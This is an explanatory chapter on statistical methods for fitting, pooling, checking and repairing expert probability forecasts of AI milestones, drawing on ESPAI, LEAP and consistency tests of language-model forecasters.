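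When no curve matches all three answers, the software looks for the curve with the smallest total error. Until the reanalysis, ESPAI's analysts measured error by the squared difference between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's. Adamczewski found that when the fit was poor, the chosen curve often matched two answers closely and ignored the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the probability left for later years from 10% to 0.02%.

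Under squared error, a curve that overshoots a 90% answer adds at most 0.01 to the total error, however badly it distorts the forecast, because no probability can exceed 100%. A curve that misses a 50% answer can add up to 0.25. In Adamczewski's examples of curves that ignored an answer, the ignored answer was always the 10% or the 90% one.

He recommends measuring error by *log loss* instead. For each answer, with p as the respondent's probability and q as the curve's, the loss is

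−[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Log loss is smallest when q equals p and grows quickly when q approaches 0% or 100% but p doesn't. Moving q from p = 90% to 99.98% adds about 26 times as much log loss as moving it from p = 50% to 59.98%, though the squared errors are identical. With log loss, the gamma curves still missed some answers but no longer ignored any. He informally estimated that squared error had produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

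Adamczewski then replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three answers. He developed the method himself and it is partly proprietary, but anyone can download the fitted curves and the rest of the code. Changing the loss function hardly affected the pooled forecast, and the flexible curves affected it barely more. Two other standard families, the Weibull and the generalised gamma, also had little effect. He suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones matter so little.

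This supports ESPAI's headline dates, and it is more credible because the person reporting it wrote software that turned out to be mostly unnecessary for those dates. The result doesn't extend to individual forecasts. For example, the original curves give the wrong count of respondents who see at least a 5% chance that HLMI takes more than 150 years. Even a curve that passes through all of a respondent's answers is still a guess about years the answers don't cover, such as years 13 and 14.

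### What happens to "never"

A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a chance that the milestone never arrives. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years. The exact number made no difference to their results, but that doesn't show that the fitted curves preserved respondents' doubts about whether the milestone would ever arrive.

Suppose an expert gives 10 years for a 10% chance of a machine electrician, 30 years for 50%, and "never" for 90%. Her third answer implies at least a 10% chance that no machine electrician will ever exist. If "never" is entered as 100 million years, the gamma curve with the smallest squared error passes through her first two answers and reaches 90% in just under 70 years. By year 100 million it is at 100%, which misses her third answer by 10 points but adds only 0.01 to the squared error. The fit effectively ignores that answer,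 so entering "never" as 10,000 years would produce the same curve, which has also reached 100% by then.

By contrast, if someone gives 10 years for 10% and "never" for both 50% and 90%, the best curve rises so slowly that it is still below 20% after a thousand years. For practical purposes, this preserves the probability she left unassigned, though the curve places much of it on extremely distant dates. The fit can therefore treat two people who both doubt that the milestone will ever arrive very differently, depending on whether they answer "never" once or twice.

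Fixed-years answers have the same problem, even though no one types "never". A respondent who gives 5%, 10% and 15% for 10, 20 and 50 years may think the probability will never go much higher, but her fitted curve must still climb to 100%. Surveys can solve this by also asking for the chance that the milestone ever arrives, so that analysts can let the curve level off at that value. Analysts shouldn't estimate this ceiling from the existing three answers, because the curve would then have three adjustable numbers (shape, scale and ceiling) for three answers, and many different ceilings could fit almost equally well.

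### Three experts and three periods

After fitting the curves, researchers have to combine them. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a few periods than with whole curves. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla give these forecasts for a machine electrician:

| | By 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Carla | 20% | 10% | 70% |

Each forecast is coherent, but the median for each period is 20%, so the three medians add up to 60%, which is 40 points short of 100%. The mean for each period is 33.3%, and the three means add up to 100%.

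Taking medians of the cumulative probabilities instead avoids the missing points. The three experts give 70%, 10% and 20% by 2030, with a median of 20%, and 90%, 80% and 30% by 2040, with a median of 80%. These medians are coherent, because median cumulative probabilities never fall over time if no expert's do. But subtracting them gives 60% for 2031 to 2040, although the experts' median answer for that period was 20% and only Ben gave more than 20%. An analyst could report either figure to a ministry and truthfully say that it came from taking medians.

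The mean avoids this conflict, giving 33.3% for the middle period by either method. As long as the same people answer all the questions, the mean of coherent forecasts satisfies every coherence rule, including the rules that link three or more answers about different milestones. For two deadlines, the coherent forecasts fill a triangle when plotted as points, and the average of any points in a triangle is also inside it.

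### Averaging odds

A third way to combine experts' forecasts is to convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert the result back into a probability. For n experts, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of their odds.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than averaging the probabilities does. In Adamczewski's example, two experts give 1% and 10%, so their mean probability is 5.5%. If the first expert lowers her forecast to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%, even though she now considers the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the expert who says 0.1% has good reason to be so sure.

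The table applies all three methods to Ana, Ben and Carla, with rounded figures.

| Method | By 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | Later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, by either route | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Median of each period | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Median of cumulative answers, then subtraction | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Averaged odds for each period | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 86% |
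| Averaged odds of cumulative answers, then subtraction | 28.7% | 42.7% | 28.7% | 100% |

Averaging experts' odds has the same weakness as taking the median. It keeps the cumulative curve from falling, but if the analyst combines the probabilities for each period separately, they don't total 100%. The middle period's probability also depends on whether the analyst combines the experts' probabilities for that period directly or subtracts one combined cumulative probability from the next.

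A more serious practical problem with averaging odds is that one person who answers 0% forces the combined probability to 0%, and one who answers 100% forces it to 100%. If a panel contains both, the method gives no answer. Many ESPAI respondents do answer 0% or 100%, and for almost any year many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried replacing the extreme values with milder ones, but the result depended heavily on the cut-off. For HLMI and FAOL, averaging odds came close to the ordinary mean only when he treated everything below about 10% as 10% and everything above about 90% as 90%. He calls this quite extreme, since the survey asks half its respondents for 10% and 90% dates.

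The method can work on other data. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson fitted a gamma curve to each forecast in a set of AGI forecasts and averaged the odds. This gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2024, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2104, which he describes as close to the results of the original method. The forecasts are too old to be useful as predictions, but the similar results show that the choice between averaging odds and averaging probabilities doesn't always matter much.

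### Averaging dates

Researchers can also fix a probability and average the dates at which the experts' cumulative forecasts reach it. This keeps the dates in order, so the combined curve can't fall, but it can favour a period that every expert considers impossible. If one expert is certain that a machine electrician will arrive between 2030 and 2034, and another is certain of 2060 to 2064, averaging their dates puts all the probability on 2045 to 2049. Averaging their probabilities instead puts 50% on each expert's period and none on 2045 to 2049.

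Very late dates cause worse problems for averaging. In ESPAI's 2023 data, the median date for a 90% chance of FAOL was 100 years away, but the mean was 1.01 million years away. Because the team entered "never" as 100 million years, about one "never" per hundred respondents would be enough to produce this mean. If "never" counted as infinity, a single such answer would make the mean infinite.

The median of the dates has neither of these faults, and it produces the same curve as the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski says this is probably a theorem, and it is easy to prove for an odd number of experts with steadily rising curves. The median probability for a year is at least 50% when more than half of the experts give at least 50% by that year. Those experts have 50% dates no later than that year, so the median 50% date is no later either. The same argument works for every other probability.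 With an even number of experts, the two curves can differ slightly, because the usual median is then the average of the two middle values.

### Means and medians in ESPAI

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes its headline date as the 50% point of an equal mixture of the respondents' gamma curves, which is the same as averaging their probabilities for each year. All the waves through 2023 used this method. When *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that the 2023 survey "puts the median at 2047" for HLMI, it is therefore giving the median of the averaged curve, not the median respondent's answer.

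The raw fixed-years answers, which AI Impacts published with the reanalysis, show the effect of the pooling rule without any fitted curves:

| Chance of | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

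For early dates, the means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave high probabilities. For late dates the pattern reverses, because most respondents are nearly certain and a minority of sceptics lowers the mean. The median curve is therefore steeper, with less probability at both ends and more in the middle.

Adamczewski recommends the median, and the reanalysis gives these dates for his preferred forecast and the earlier ones:

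| Pooled forecast from the 2023 data | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL: gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both milestones together: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date for FAOL is 2110 here but 2116 in the published survey and elsewhere in the reanalysis. The 80% date is more than eight centuries away and mostly reflects how gamma curves behave far beyond the experts' answers.

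The last row differs from the others only partly because of the median. Adamczewski also switched to flexible curves and merged the two milestones, giving them equal weight. The table lets us estimate the median's effect. In 2048, HLMI is just above 50% and FAOL just below 20%, so an equal average of the two would be about 35%, but his combined curve is at 20%. In 2103, HLMI is below 80% and FAOL below 50%, so their average would be below 65%, but his curve is at 80%. Since the choice of curve family made little difference, most of these shifts must come from the median.

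The median puts a 60% probability on the window between 2048 and 2103, while the mean would put no more than about 30% on it. A planner who used the median would therefore see a transition concentrated in the second half of this century instead of one spread over a much longer time.

A median can also jump when a panel splits into two camps, as ESPAI's respondents do over FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of fitted curves near 0% and another near 100%. Suppose 51 of 100 experts give a milestone a 2% chance by some year and 49 give it 98%. The median is 2% and the mean is about 49%. If two experts move from 2% to 98%, the median becomes 98% and the mean rises by about 2 points. When a small shift like this occurs between two deadlines, the medians can place almost all of the probability in that window.

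Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and he chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether dates or probabilities are pooled. That is a weak reason to prefer it for dividing a forecast into windows. The mean is better for this, because the mean probability for a window always equals the difference between the mean probabilities at its start and end. His other recommendation, to show the range of opinion around the pooled curve, is more valuable. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%, and no method of combining them removes that disagreement.

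AI Impacts plans to use his code for later waves. Before comparing the newest wave's HLMI date of 2042 (reported in Portfolio) with the earlier 2047, readers should therefore check that both dates come from the same pooling method.

### A pooled rate that falls

Averaging probabilities can make progress appear to slow down even if no expert expects it to. Suppose Ana thinks a machine electrician has a 20% chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already, and Ben thinks the chance is 1%. Their averaged forecast gives a 10.5% chance for the first year, but only about 3% for the eleventh year if the machine hasn't arrived by then.

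The change comes from the weights. Ana's forecast gave only a 10.7% chance of ten years without a machine electrician, while Ben's gave 90.4%. The pooled hazard for the eleventh year weights each expert's rate by the probability that she or he gave to reaching it:

(0.107 × 20% + 0.904 × 1%) / (0.107 + 0.904) = 3.0%

| Year, if no machine electrician has arrived | Ana | Ben | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
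| 1st | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
| 6th | 20% | 1% | 5.9% |
| 11th | 20% | 1% | 3.0% |
| 21st | 20% | 1% | 1.3% |

The arithmetic is the same as for one forecaster who is unsure whether she lives in a fast world or a slow one, but with experts, a new survey can give a different result from updating the old one. If a researcher surveys Ana and Ben again after ten years without an arrival and neither has changed their mind, their average is 10.5%, whereas updating the old survey for those ten years gives 3.0%. The update reduces Ana's weight because the milestone has not arrived, while the new survey weights the two experts equally. The 3.0% is the better forecast if the experts originally disagreed about a fixed but unknown rate, since ten years without an arrival is strong evidence for Ben's lower rate. The 10.5% could be better if Ana has kept her 20% because of new evidence, such as a successful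 trial in the ninth year.

A researcher could instead average the hazards, which keeps the pooled rate at 10.5% every year. The result would be coherent, but the pooled chance of a machine electrician within ten years would be 67%, while the experts' own ten-year probabilities of 89% and 10% average 49%.

ESPAI's pooled curves also have falling hazards. For HLMI in 2023, the dates for 20%, 50% and 80% imply that the yearly chance of reaching the milestone, if it hasn't yet been reached, is about 2.9% between 2031 and 2047 and 1.4% between 2047 and 2110. For FAOL, it falls from about 0.8% before 2110 to 0.1% afterwards. Some individual gamma curves have falling hazards too, so pooling may not explain all of the decline. Still, these figures aren't good evidence that AI researchers expect progress to slow down after 2047. Testing that would require examining each respondent's hazards before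 combining them.

### How LEAP combines its panel

LEAP reports the median expert's answer for most questions. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the median for each of the experts' 25%, 50% and 75% dates for AGI, which keeps the dates in order. Where each person's answers must total 100%, LEAP reports means so that the group's answers also total 100%. In the same survey wave, experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI's impact by 2040 would match that of electricity, 24% that it would match agriculture, and 11% that it would match the rise of humans. The rest went to lower levels of impact.

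To show the full range of expert opinion, LEAP also builds a pooled distribution, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes. For a quantity such as the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the researchers combine the experts' 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles in three steps:

1. They fit a curve to each expert's percentiles. If the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, they use a beta distribution, another two-parameter family. If it has only one limit, they use a gamma.
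2. They choose the curve whose percentiles have the smallest squared differences from the expert's. ESPAI's original method compares probabilities instead.
3. They mix the experts' curves, with weights that adjust for the makeup of the panel. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists each count for a quarter, although policy specialists made up about a third of the respondents.

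The mixture is an average of probabilities, so the chances it gives to different ranges always add up to 100%. But no expert gave a percentile below the 25th or above the 75th, so half of each person's probability lies in the tails, where the curve is fitted to only one answer, at the tail's edge. The researchers warn that the results may be less reliable there. If someone used the same method for arrival dates, the chance of a very early milestone would depend heavily on how the curve extends beyond the experts' answers.

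The mixture is usually wider than a typical expert's forecast. For work hours in 2030, the medians of the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while the mixture's were 7.3% and 34.6%. The researchers separate the two sources of this spread with a standard formula:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

For this question, the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance and disagreement between them for 47%. Across all such questions in the first three waves, the shares are 49% and 51%. Reporting only the typical expert's uncertainty would therefore leave out about half of the variance.

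A wide mixture can still be inaccurate. In a footnote, the LEAP researchers cite earlier work showing that combining well-calibrated forecasts in this way yields miscalibrated ones. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Suppose two such experts start at 50% for a machine electrician by 2035, and each sees a different, independent trial that raises her forecast to 80%. Their average is 80%, but someone who had seen both trials should go to about 94%, because each trial multiplies the odds by four. AI experts mostly read the same papers and watch the same demonstrations, so their evidence overlaps and the right correction would be much smaller. Its size is hard to estimate until enough of their forecasts can be checked against outcomes.

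## Finding and repairing incoherent forecasts

Averaging coherent forecasts gives a coherent result, but some experts contradict themselves. Researchers can then drop the expert's answers, change them by a fixed rule, or ask her to reconsider them. ESPAI's team drops answers in which the probability is lower for a later deadline. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) first asked experts to reconsider their answers.

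### Seven checks on economic forecasts

Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered the American economy, not the arrival dates of AI milestones. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They forecast figures such as GDP growth for 2030 and 2050, once overall and once for each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid AI progress), and said how likely each scenario was. The overall forecast has to agree with the scenario forecasts, just as the cumulative probability for a date has to agree with the probabilities for the time windows before it.

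The researchers ran seven checks on each participant's median forecasts:

| What they compared | When they flagged the answers |
|---|---|
| The overall forecast with the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities | The gap was more than five times the overall forecast |
| The overall forecast with the three scenario forecasts | It was higher or lower than all three |
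| The scenario forecasts with each other | The moderate one wasn't between the slow and rapid ones |
| The direction of AI's effect with other participants' answers | It contradicted more than 85% of participants |
| The direction of AI's effect in 2030 and 2050 | The two differed |
| Each forecast with generous limits, such as −2% to 30% for yearly GDP growth | It was outside the limits |
| Unemployment with the shares of workers in three sectors | The total was above 100% |

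Several of these checks only flag possible typing errors and unusual opinions. An expert can reasonably think that AI will lower employment by 2030 and raise it by 2050. But someone who forecasts growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% in the three scenarios can't coherently forecast 5% overall, because one of the scenarios has to happen.

The check on the weighted average is very lenient. Suppose a participant gives rapid progress an 80% chance and the other scenarios 10% each, and forecasts growth of 2%, 3% and 8% under slow, moderate and rapid progress. The weighted average is 6.9%. An overall forecast of 2.5% would still pass, because the check would flag it only if the weighted average exceeded 15%. The gap is large enough to ask him about, though it doesn't prove that he contradicted himself, because medians don't average exactly.

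The researchers emailed experts and superforecasters whose answers were flagged, explaining the check and listing the flagged answers. They told recipients to leave the answers unchanged if they reflected what they believed, and offered $50 to those who spent substantial time on the review. They didn't contact the public. They then removed a participant's forecasts for an outcome only if the overall forecast was still outside the range of the scenario forecasts.

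The charts of GDP growth leave out anyone with a missing forecast for either year, so they show how many people this affected. They omit 13 of the 159 experts and superforecasters (8%) and 140 of the 401 members of the public (35%). For the share of adults in the labour force, the charts omit 11% of the first group and 44% of the public. The chance to revise probably explains part of the difference, but experts may also have made fewer mistakes to begin with, and the survey data aren't enough to separate the two effects.

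The group medians barely moved. No group's overall forecast of GDP growth changed by more than 0.2 percentage points. Forecasts for the rapid scenario changed a little more:

| Median growth forecast under rapid progress | 2030, before and after | 2050, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5%, 3.3% | 3.5%, 3.5% |
| AI experts | 4.0%, 3.7% | 5.4%, 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.9%, 3.7% | 4.5%, 4.0% |
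| General public | 3.8%, 3.5% | 5.0%, 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues call the differences small, which is fair for medians, since a few strange answers barely change a median. The checks matter more to anyone using the individual forecasts. The table also shows that the people who failed the checks weren't a random sample. All of the change in the public's results comes from dropping people, so those dropped must have tended to forecast faster growth than those who stayed.

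### Ask again, drop or correct

If an expert says 40% by 2030 and 30% by 2035, only she knows which figure she got wrong, so asking her is the only one of the three remedies that can recover what she meant. Asking takes time and money, however, and if she learns exactly which rule she broke, she can change one number just enough to satisfy it without rethinking her forecast about robots.

Dropping answers takes little effort and avoids attributing to respondents forecasts they didn't give, but it can bias the results, as ESPAI's rule probably does towards later dates. Correcting answers by rule keeps everyone in the sample and requires no extra work from respondents, but it relies on an assumption about what went wrong.

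### Rescaling the windows

If the probabilities for the windows and the remainder don't add up to 100%, the simplest correction is to divide each one by the total. If an expert gives 25%, 30%, 30% and 30%, the total is 115%, so dividing by 1.15 gives 21.7% for the earliest window and 26.1% for each of the others.

Dividing each probability by the total is the right correction if the expert overstated every window by the same factor. For example, if she had no reason to favour any of four windows but gave each 33% when asked about it separately, dividing by the total of 132% returns each to 25%. If she overstated only one window, dividing makes the other three too low.

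Another rule looks for the set of probabilities that adds up to 100% with the smallest total squared change. It usually subtracts the same number of points from each answer, which is hard on small probabilities. Suppose a sceptic's answers also total 115%:

| | Up to 2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2045 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His answers | 2% | 3% | 30% | 80% |
| Divided by 1.15 | 1.7% | 2.6% | 26.1% | 69.6% |
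| Least squared change | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The least-squares rule reduces his 5% chance of a machine electrician by 2035 to zero, because subtracting equal amounts would have made the probabilities for both early windows negative. Division keeps most of the 5%, so a government that worries about unlikely early arrivals should prefer it.

Neither rule makes sense if the survey didn't ask for the remainder. An expert who gives 20%, 25% and 25% for the three windows has probably left 30% for later or never. Dividing each number by 0.70 would raise her probability that the machine arrives by 2045 from 70% to 100%.

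### Moving cumulative probabilities

For cumulative probabilities, the usual rule makes the smallest total squared change after which the curve no longer falls. Mathematicians call this a *projection*, because it moves the answers to the nearest point in the set of coherent forecasts. Suppose an expert gives 20% by 2030, 50% by 2035, 40% by 2040, 30% by 2045 and 70% by 2050. A researcher can find the projection by hand:

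1. Start at the earliest date and move forward until an answer is lower than the one before it. Here, the 40% for 2040 follows 50% for 2035.
2. Replace both answers with their average, which is 45%.
3. Continue to the next date. The 30% for 2045 is lower than 45%, so average all three original answers (50%, 40% and 30%) to get 40%.
4. Check backwards as well. If the new average were lower than the answer for 2030, that answer would have to join the group. It isn't, because 40% is above 20%.

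The result is 20%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 70%. This curve has the smallest total squared distance from her answers of any curve that never falls.

The corrected curve is flat between 2035 and 2045, so it assigns zero probability to a machine electrician arriving in those ten years, which the forecaster almost certainly doesn't believe. Whenever the original probabilities fall from one date to a later one, projection leaves at least one interval with zero probability. The method is therefore much better suited to making forecasts for different deadlines consistent than to estimating the probability of arrival within an interval.

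Projection does worse still when the respondent has misread the question. The respondent who entered 50%, 30% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years probably meant 50%, 80% and 90%, but projection gives 30% for all three, which is 60 points too low for the last deadline if he did. Dropping his answers, as ESPAI does, is better than projecting them, and sending him a short message to ask what he meant would be better than either.

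The same principle applies when a survey asks about both windows and deadlines. Suppose an expert gives 20% for the years up to 2030, 25% for 2031 to 2035, and 55% for arrival by 2035. The two windows sum to 45%, 10 points less than the deadline forecast. Minimizing the sum of squared changes splits this gap equally among the three answers, giving 23.3%, 28.3% and 51.7%.

### Pooling people who contradict themselves

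In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006), Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi combined probability estimates from judges who each assess their own selection of events, some of them simple and some logical combinations of others. Different judges' estimates can contradict each other, so the method looks for the coherent forecast with the smallest total squared distance from all the estimates.

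Suppose Ana answers only for 2030 and gives 40%, while Ben and Carla answer only for 2035 and give 20% and 40%. Averaging by date gives 40% by 2030 and 30% by 2035, which is impossible. The nearest coherent forecast is 33.3% for both dates, the average of all three answers. The 2035 figure moves less because it averages two answers. When everyone answers every question coherently, the method gives the ordinary average.

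Finding the nearest coherent forecast becomes very slow when there are many events with complicated logical links. Joel Predd, Osherson and two colleagues made the calculation manageable in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) by enforcing the rules within small groups of related events, one group after another, instead of across all events at once. Their method also lets experts skip questions they don't feel able to answer.

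The method of finding the nearest coherent forecast could be applied to ESPAI, whose respondents each see a random part of the survey, but the researchers would first have to decide which milestones imply which. In 2023, the mean chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If HLMI implies FAOL and the two forecasts are weighted equally, the nearest coherent forecast gives 23.5% to each. This merges the two milestones, which has the same drawback as merging their dates.

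Contradictions in a person's forecasts may also help in deciding how much weight to give that person. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues asked forecasters extra questions related to the one of interest. They used the answers to correct each person's forecast, then gave less weight to people whose answers had needed larger corrections. In data from two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. Guanchun Wang and colleagues (2011) had earlier used coherence as one of two measures of credibility for about 16,000 people, who gave nearly half a million probabilities about the 2008 American presidential election.

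The extra questions can miss incoherence, because many people answer 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Someone who gives 50% for both an event and its opposite looks coherent, as does someone who gives 50% for every deadline. Asking about three or more non-overlapping windows reveals the problem, because the 50% answers then total at least 150%.

Coherence weights could help AI surveys, but they can't identify everyone with poor judgement. The sceptic who gave 1%, 2% and 5% before a machine wired a house in 2028 would have received full weight, because those probabilities were coherent. The weights also unfairly favour people whose forms leave less room for contradictions, so ESPAI's fixed-probabilities respondents would receive more weight than the fixed-years half.

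### Tests on language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of related questions, each in a fresh session so that one answer can't influence another. Few human experts would tolerate this. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used the idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to test models on questions whose right answers nobody yet knows. Yuan and colleagues recount that early models forecast sports records that got worse over time, and gave an event and its opposite probabilities that didn't total 100%.

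Paleka and a larger team extended this to ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). One of their measures is based on the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from a contradiction, as in a Dutch book. Another, which they call frequentist, compares the contradiction with what random noise in the answers would produce. They found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. This is useful because researchers can measure consistency now, even for questions that won't have answers until 2028.

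Training a model to be more accurate doesn't reliably make it consistent, though. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model on about 52,000 forecasting questions that they generated from news articles, and rewarded it for correct answers and realistic probabilities. They then ran the ten checks on the model before and after training:

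| Check | Change in sure-profit measure | Change in frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | −67% | −39% |
| A and B both happen | −75% | −42% |
| A or B happens | −12% | +28% |
| A and its opposite total 100% | +46% | +37% |
| Average over all ten checks | −15% | −4% |

Results improved a great deal on the implication check, which covers deadlines, but got worse on the simplest check, which covers an event and its opposite. The paper's main text gives overall improvements of 44% and 19%, but its detailed results give 15% and 4%. The lower figures are more reliable because they match the averages of the ten individual checks.

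### Repair with and without the reasons

Yuan and colleagues tested repair directly, starting with 1,587 questions about world events, published between May and July 2026. For each question, a language model wrote its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain in which each event implies the next. The groups averaged about seven questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 searched the news and forecast every question separately, with a written explanation.

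They then trained a smaller model to read all the questions, forecasts and explanations in a group and revise the probabilities. The training penalised squared error on the original questions, contradictions within the group, and distance from the first forecasts, all weighted roughly equally. On the test questions, the average squared error fell 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Contradictions fell by 89% for opposites, 90% for sets of alternatives and 83% for chains.

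The comparison with simpler methods shows where the gains came from. The middle column of results combines opposites with sets of alternatives.

| Method | Squared error | Totals that should be 100% | Chains of implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
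| Plain average of ten runs of each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |

Projection removed every contradiction but improved accuracy only slightly. Without the explanations, the trained model did no better than projection. The explanations help identify which contradictory number is wrong.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method needs both the related questions and the explanations. This is clearly true for coherence, but the evidence is weaker for accuracy. A model given ten runs of the same question did almost as well, and the difference was well within chance. The plain average of ten runs wasn't clearly less accurate than the full method either. Much of the accuracy gain may therefore come from having several attempts at a question, with the links between questions mainly adding consistency.

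### When projection spoils a correct answer

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the risk of projection with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The larger victory implies the smaller one, so these answers are incoherent in the same way as giving an AI milestone a 50% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. Projection changes both election probabilities to 45%.

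Projection improves both answers if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first answer was exactly right and projection makes it less accurate.

In the second case, the correction still reduces the total squared distance from the truth, from 0.04 (0 + 0.04) to 0.025 (0.0025 + 0.0225). The squared distance for the larger victory falls by more than the other rises.

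The total falls whatever the true probabilities are, because projection moves an incoherent forecast closer to every coherent point, including the true probabilities. The same geometry moved the adviser's forecast closer to every possible outcome.

This guarantee covers only the total, so a ministry that uses only the 2030 forecast could still end up with a worse one. It also didn't apply to the 2.8% improvement in the experiment, which was measured only on the original question in each group. Projection could have made the answers to those questions worse while improving the others.

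### What may carry over to experts

The geometry applies to anyone's probabilities. Explanations are probably useful for repairing people's forecasts too, because they can show which of two numbers a person thought about. If an expert writes three sentences about a robot trial due in 2029 and nothing about the 2030s, a researcher should be more reluctant to change the expert's answer for 2030 than the one for 2035. LEAP already collects written explanations, and Karger and colleagues used a language model to list the main reasons in the explanations they collected, but not to repair any forecasts.

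The size of the gains is less likely to carry over to expert surveys. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, so some of its contradictions came from random variation between runs. An ESPAI respondent sees the three deadlines together, and many answers that fall at later deadlines come from misreading the boxes. Averaging more attempts would remove the random variation but not the misunderstanding. Averaging across a large panel also already removes much of the random error in individual answers, which leaves less for a repair to improve.

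Training a similar model for AI milestones would also be difficult. Yuan and colleagues could train theirs on questions that had been settled within about a year, but few AI milestones have been settled, and those that have may not resemble the ones expected in the 2040s.

If a model rewrites an expert's numbers after reading her reasons, the new forecast may be better, but it will come partly from the model. That is acceptable if a ministry only wants the most accurate figure. A survey of what AI researchers believe should publish the original answers beside the repaired ones, or send each suggested repair to the researcher for approval.

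### Scoring dates before the milestones arrive

It is hard to test whether a repair makes forecasts of AI milestones more accurate, because most of the milestones haven't arrived. Scoring only the forecasts for those that have arrived favours people who expect everything early.

Taggart and colleagues demonstrate this by simulating 10,000 products that break down after varying numbers of months. One forecaster knows most of what determines each product's lifetime and uses that information optimally. Another has the same information but predicts breakdowns too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If only those are scored, the biased forecaster does better, with an average penalty of 0.24 against 0.32.

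The solution is to score every case, but only up to the present. For a forecast curve F, an arrival date t and a present date τ, the penalty is

∫₀^τ (outcome(s) − F(s))² ds

The term outcome(s) is 0 for dates s before the milestone arrives and 1 from its arrival onwards. The formula adds up the squared error of the cumulative probability at every moment so far. Milestones that haven't arrived count too, because a forecaster who gave one a high probability of arriving by now has made an error. The score doesn't depend on how she divided the remaining probability between later and never. The better forecaster in the simulation has the lower, and therefore better, score after six months (0.23 against 0.28) and after twelve (0.48 against 0.56).

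The same thing can happen with AI milestones. Suppose two experts make forecasts for ten milestones at the end of 2026. One gives each milestone a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and the other gives each 50%, both at a constant yearly rate. Two milestones arrive during 2029 and the other eight don't arrive by the end of 2030. Adding up the squared errors at the end of each year gives:

| | Expert who gave 20% | Expert who gave 50% |
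|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the two milestones reached | 2.74 | 1.43 |
| Penalty for the eight not reached | 0.62 | 4.20 |
| Total | 3.36 | 5.63 |

Scoring only the two arrivals would make the 50% expert look much better, although 20% is exactly the share of milestones that arrived.

Forecasters' ranking can depend on when they are scored. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who predicts breakdowns will happen later than they do outscores a less informed but unbiased one after six months, but scores worse after twelve. A score calculated in 2030 may likewise identify the best forecasters of the late 2020s, who may not be the best forecasters of the 2040s.

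Fixed-probabilities answers need a slightly different score. The researcher replaces any forecast date or arrival date later than today with today's date, then measures the gap between the two. If there is no machine electrician by the end of 2030, experts with median dates of 2037 and 2090 both have a penalty of zero, so the score can't yet distinguish them. Their 10% dates are informative sooner. The penalty on a 10% date is 0.1 for each year the forecast was too early and 0.9 for each year it was too late. An expert whose 10% date was the end of 2028 would have a penalty of 0.2 so far.

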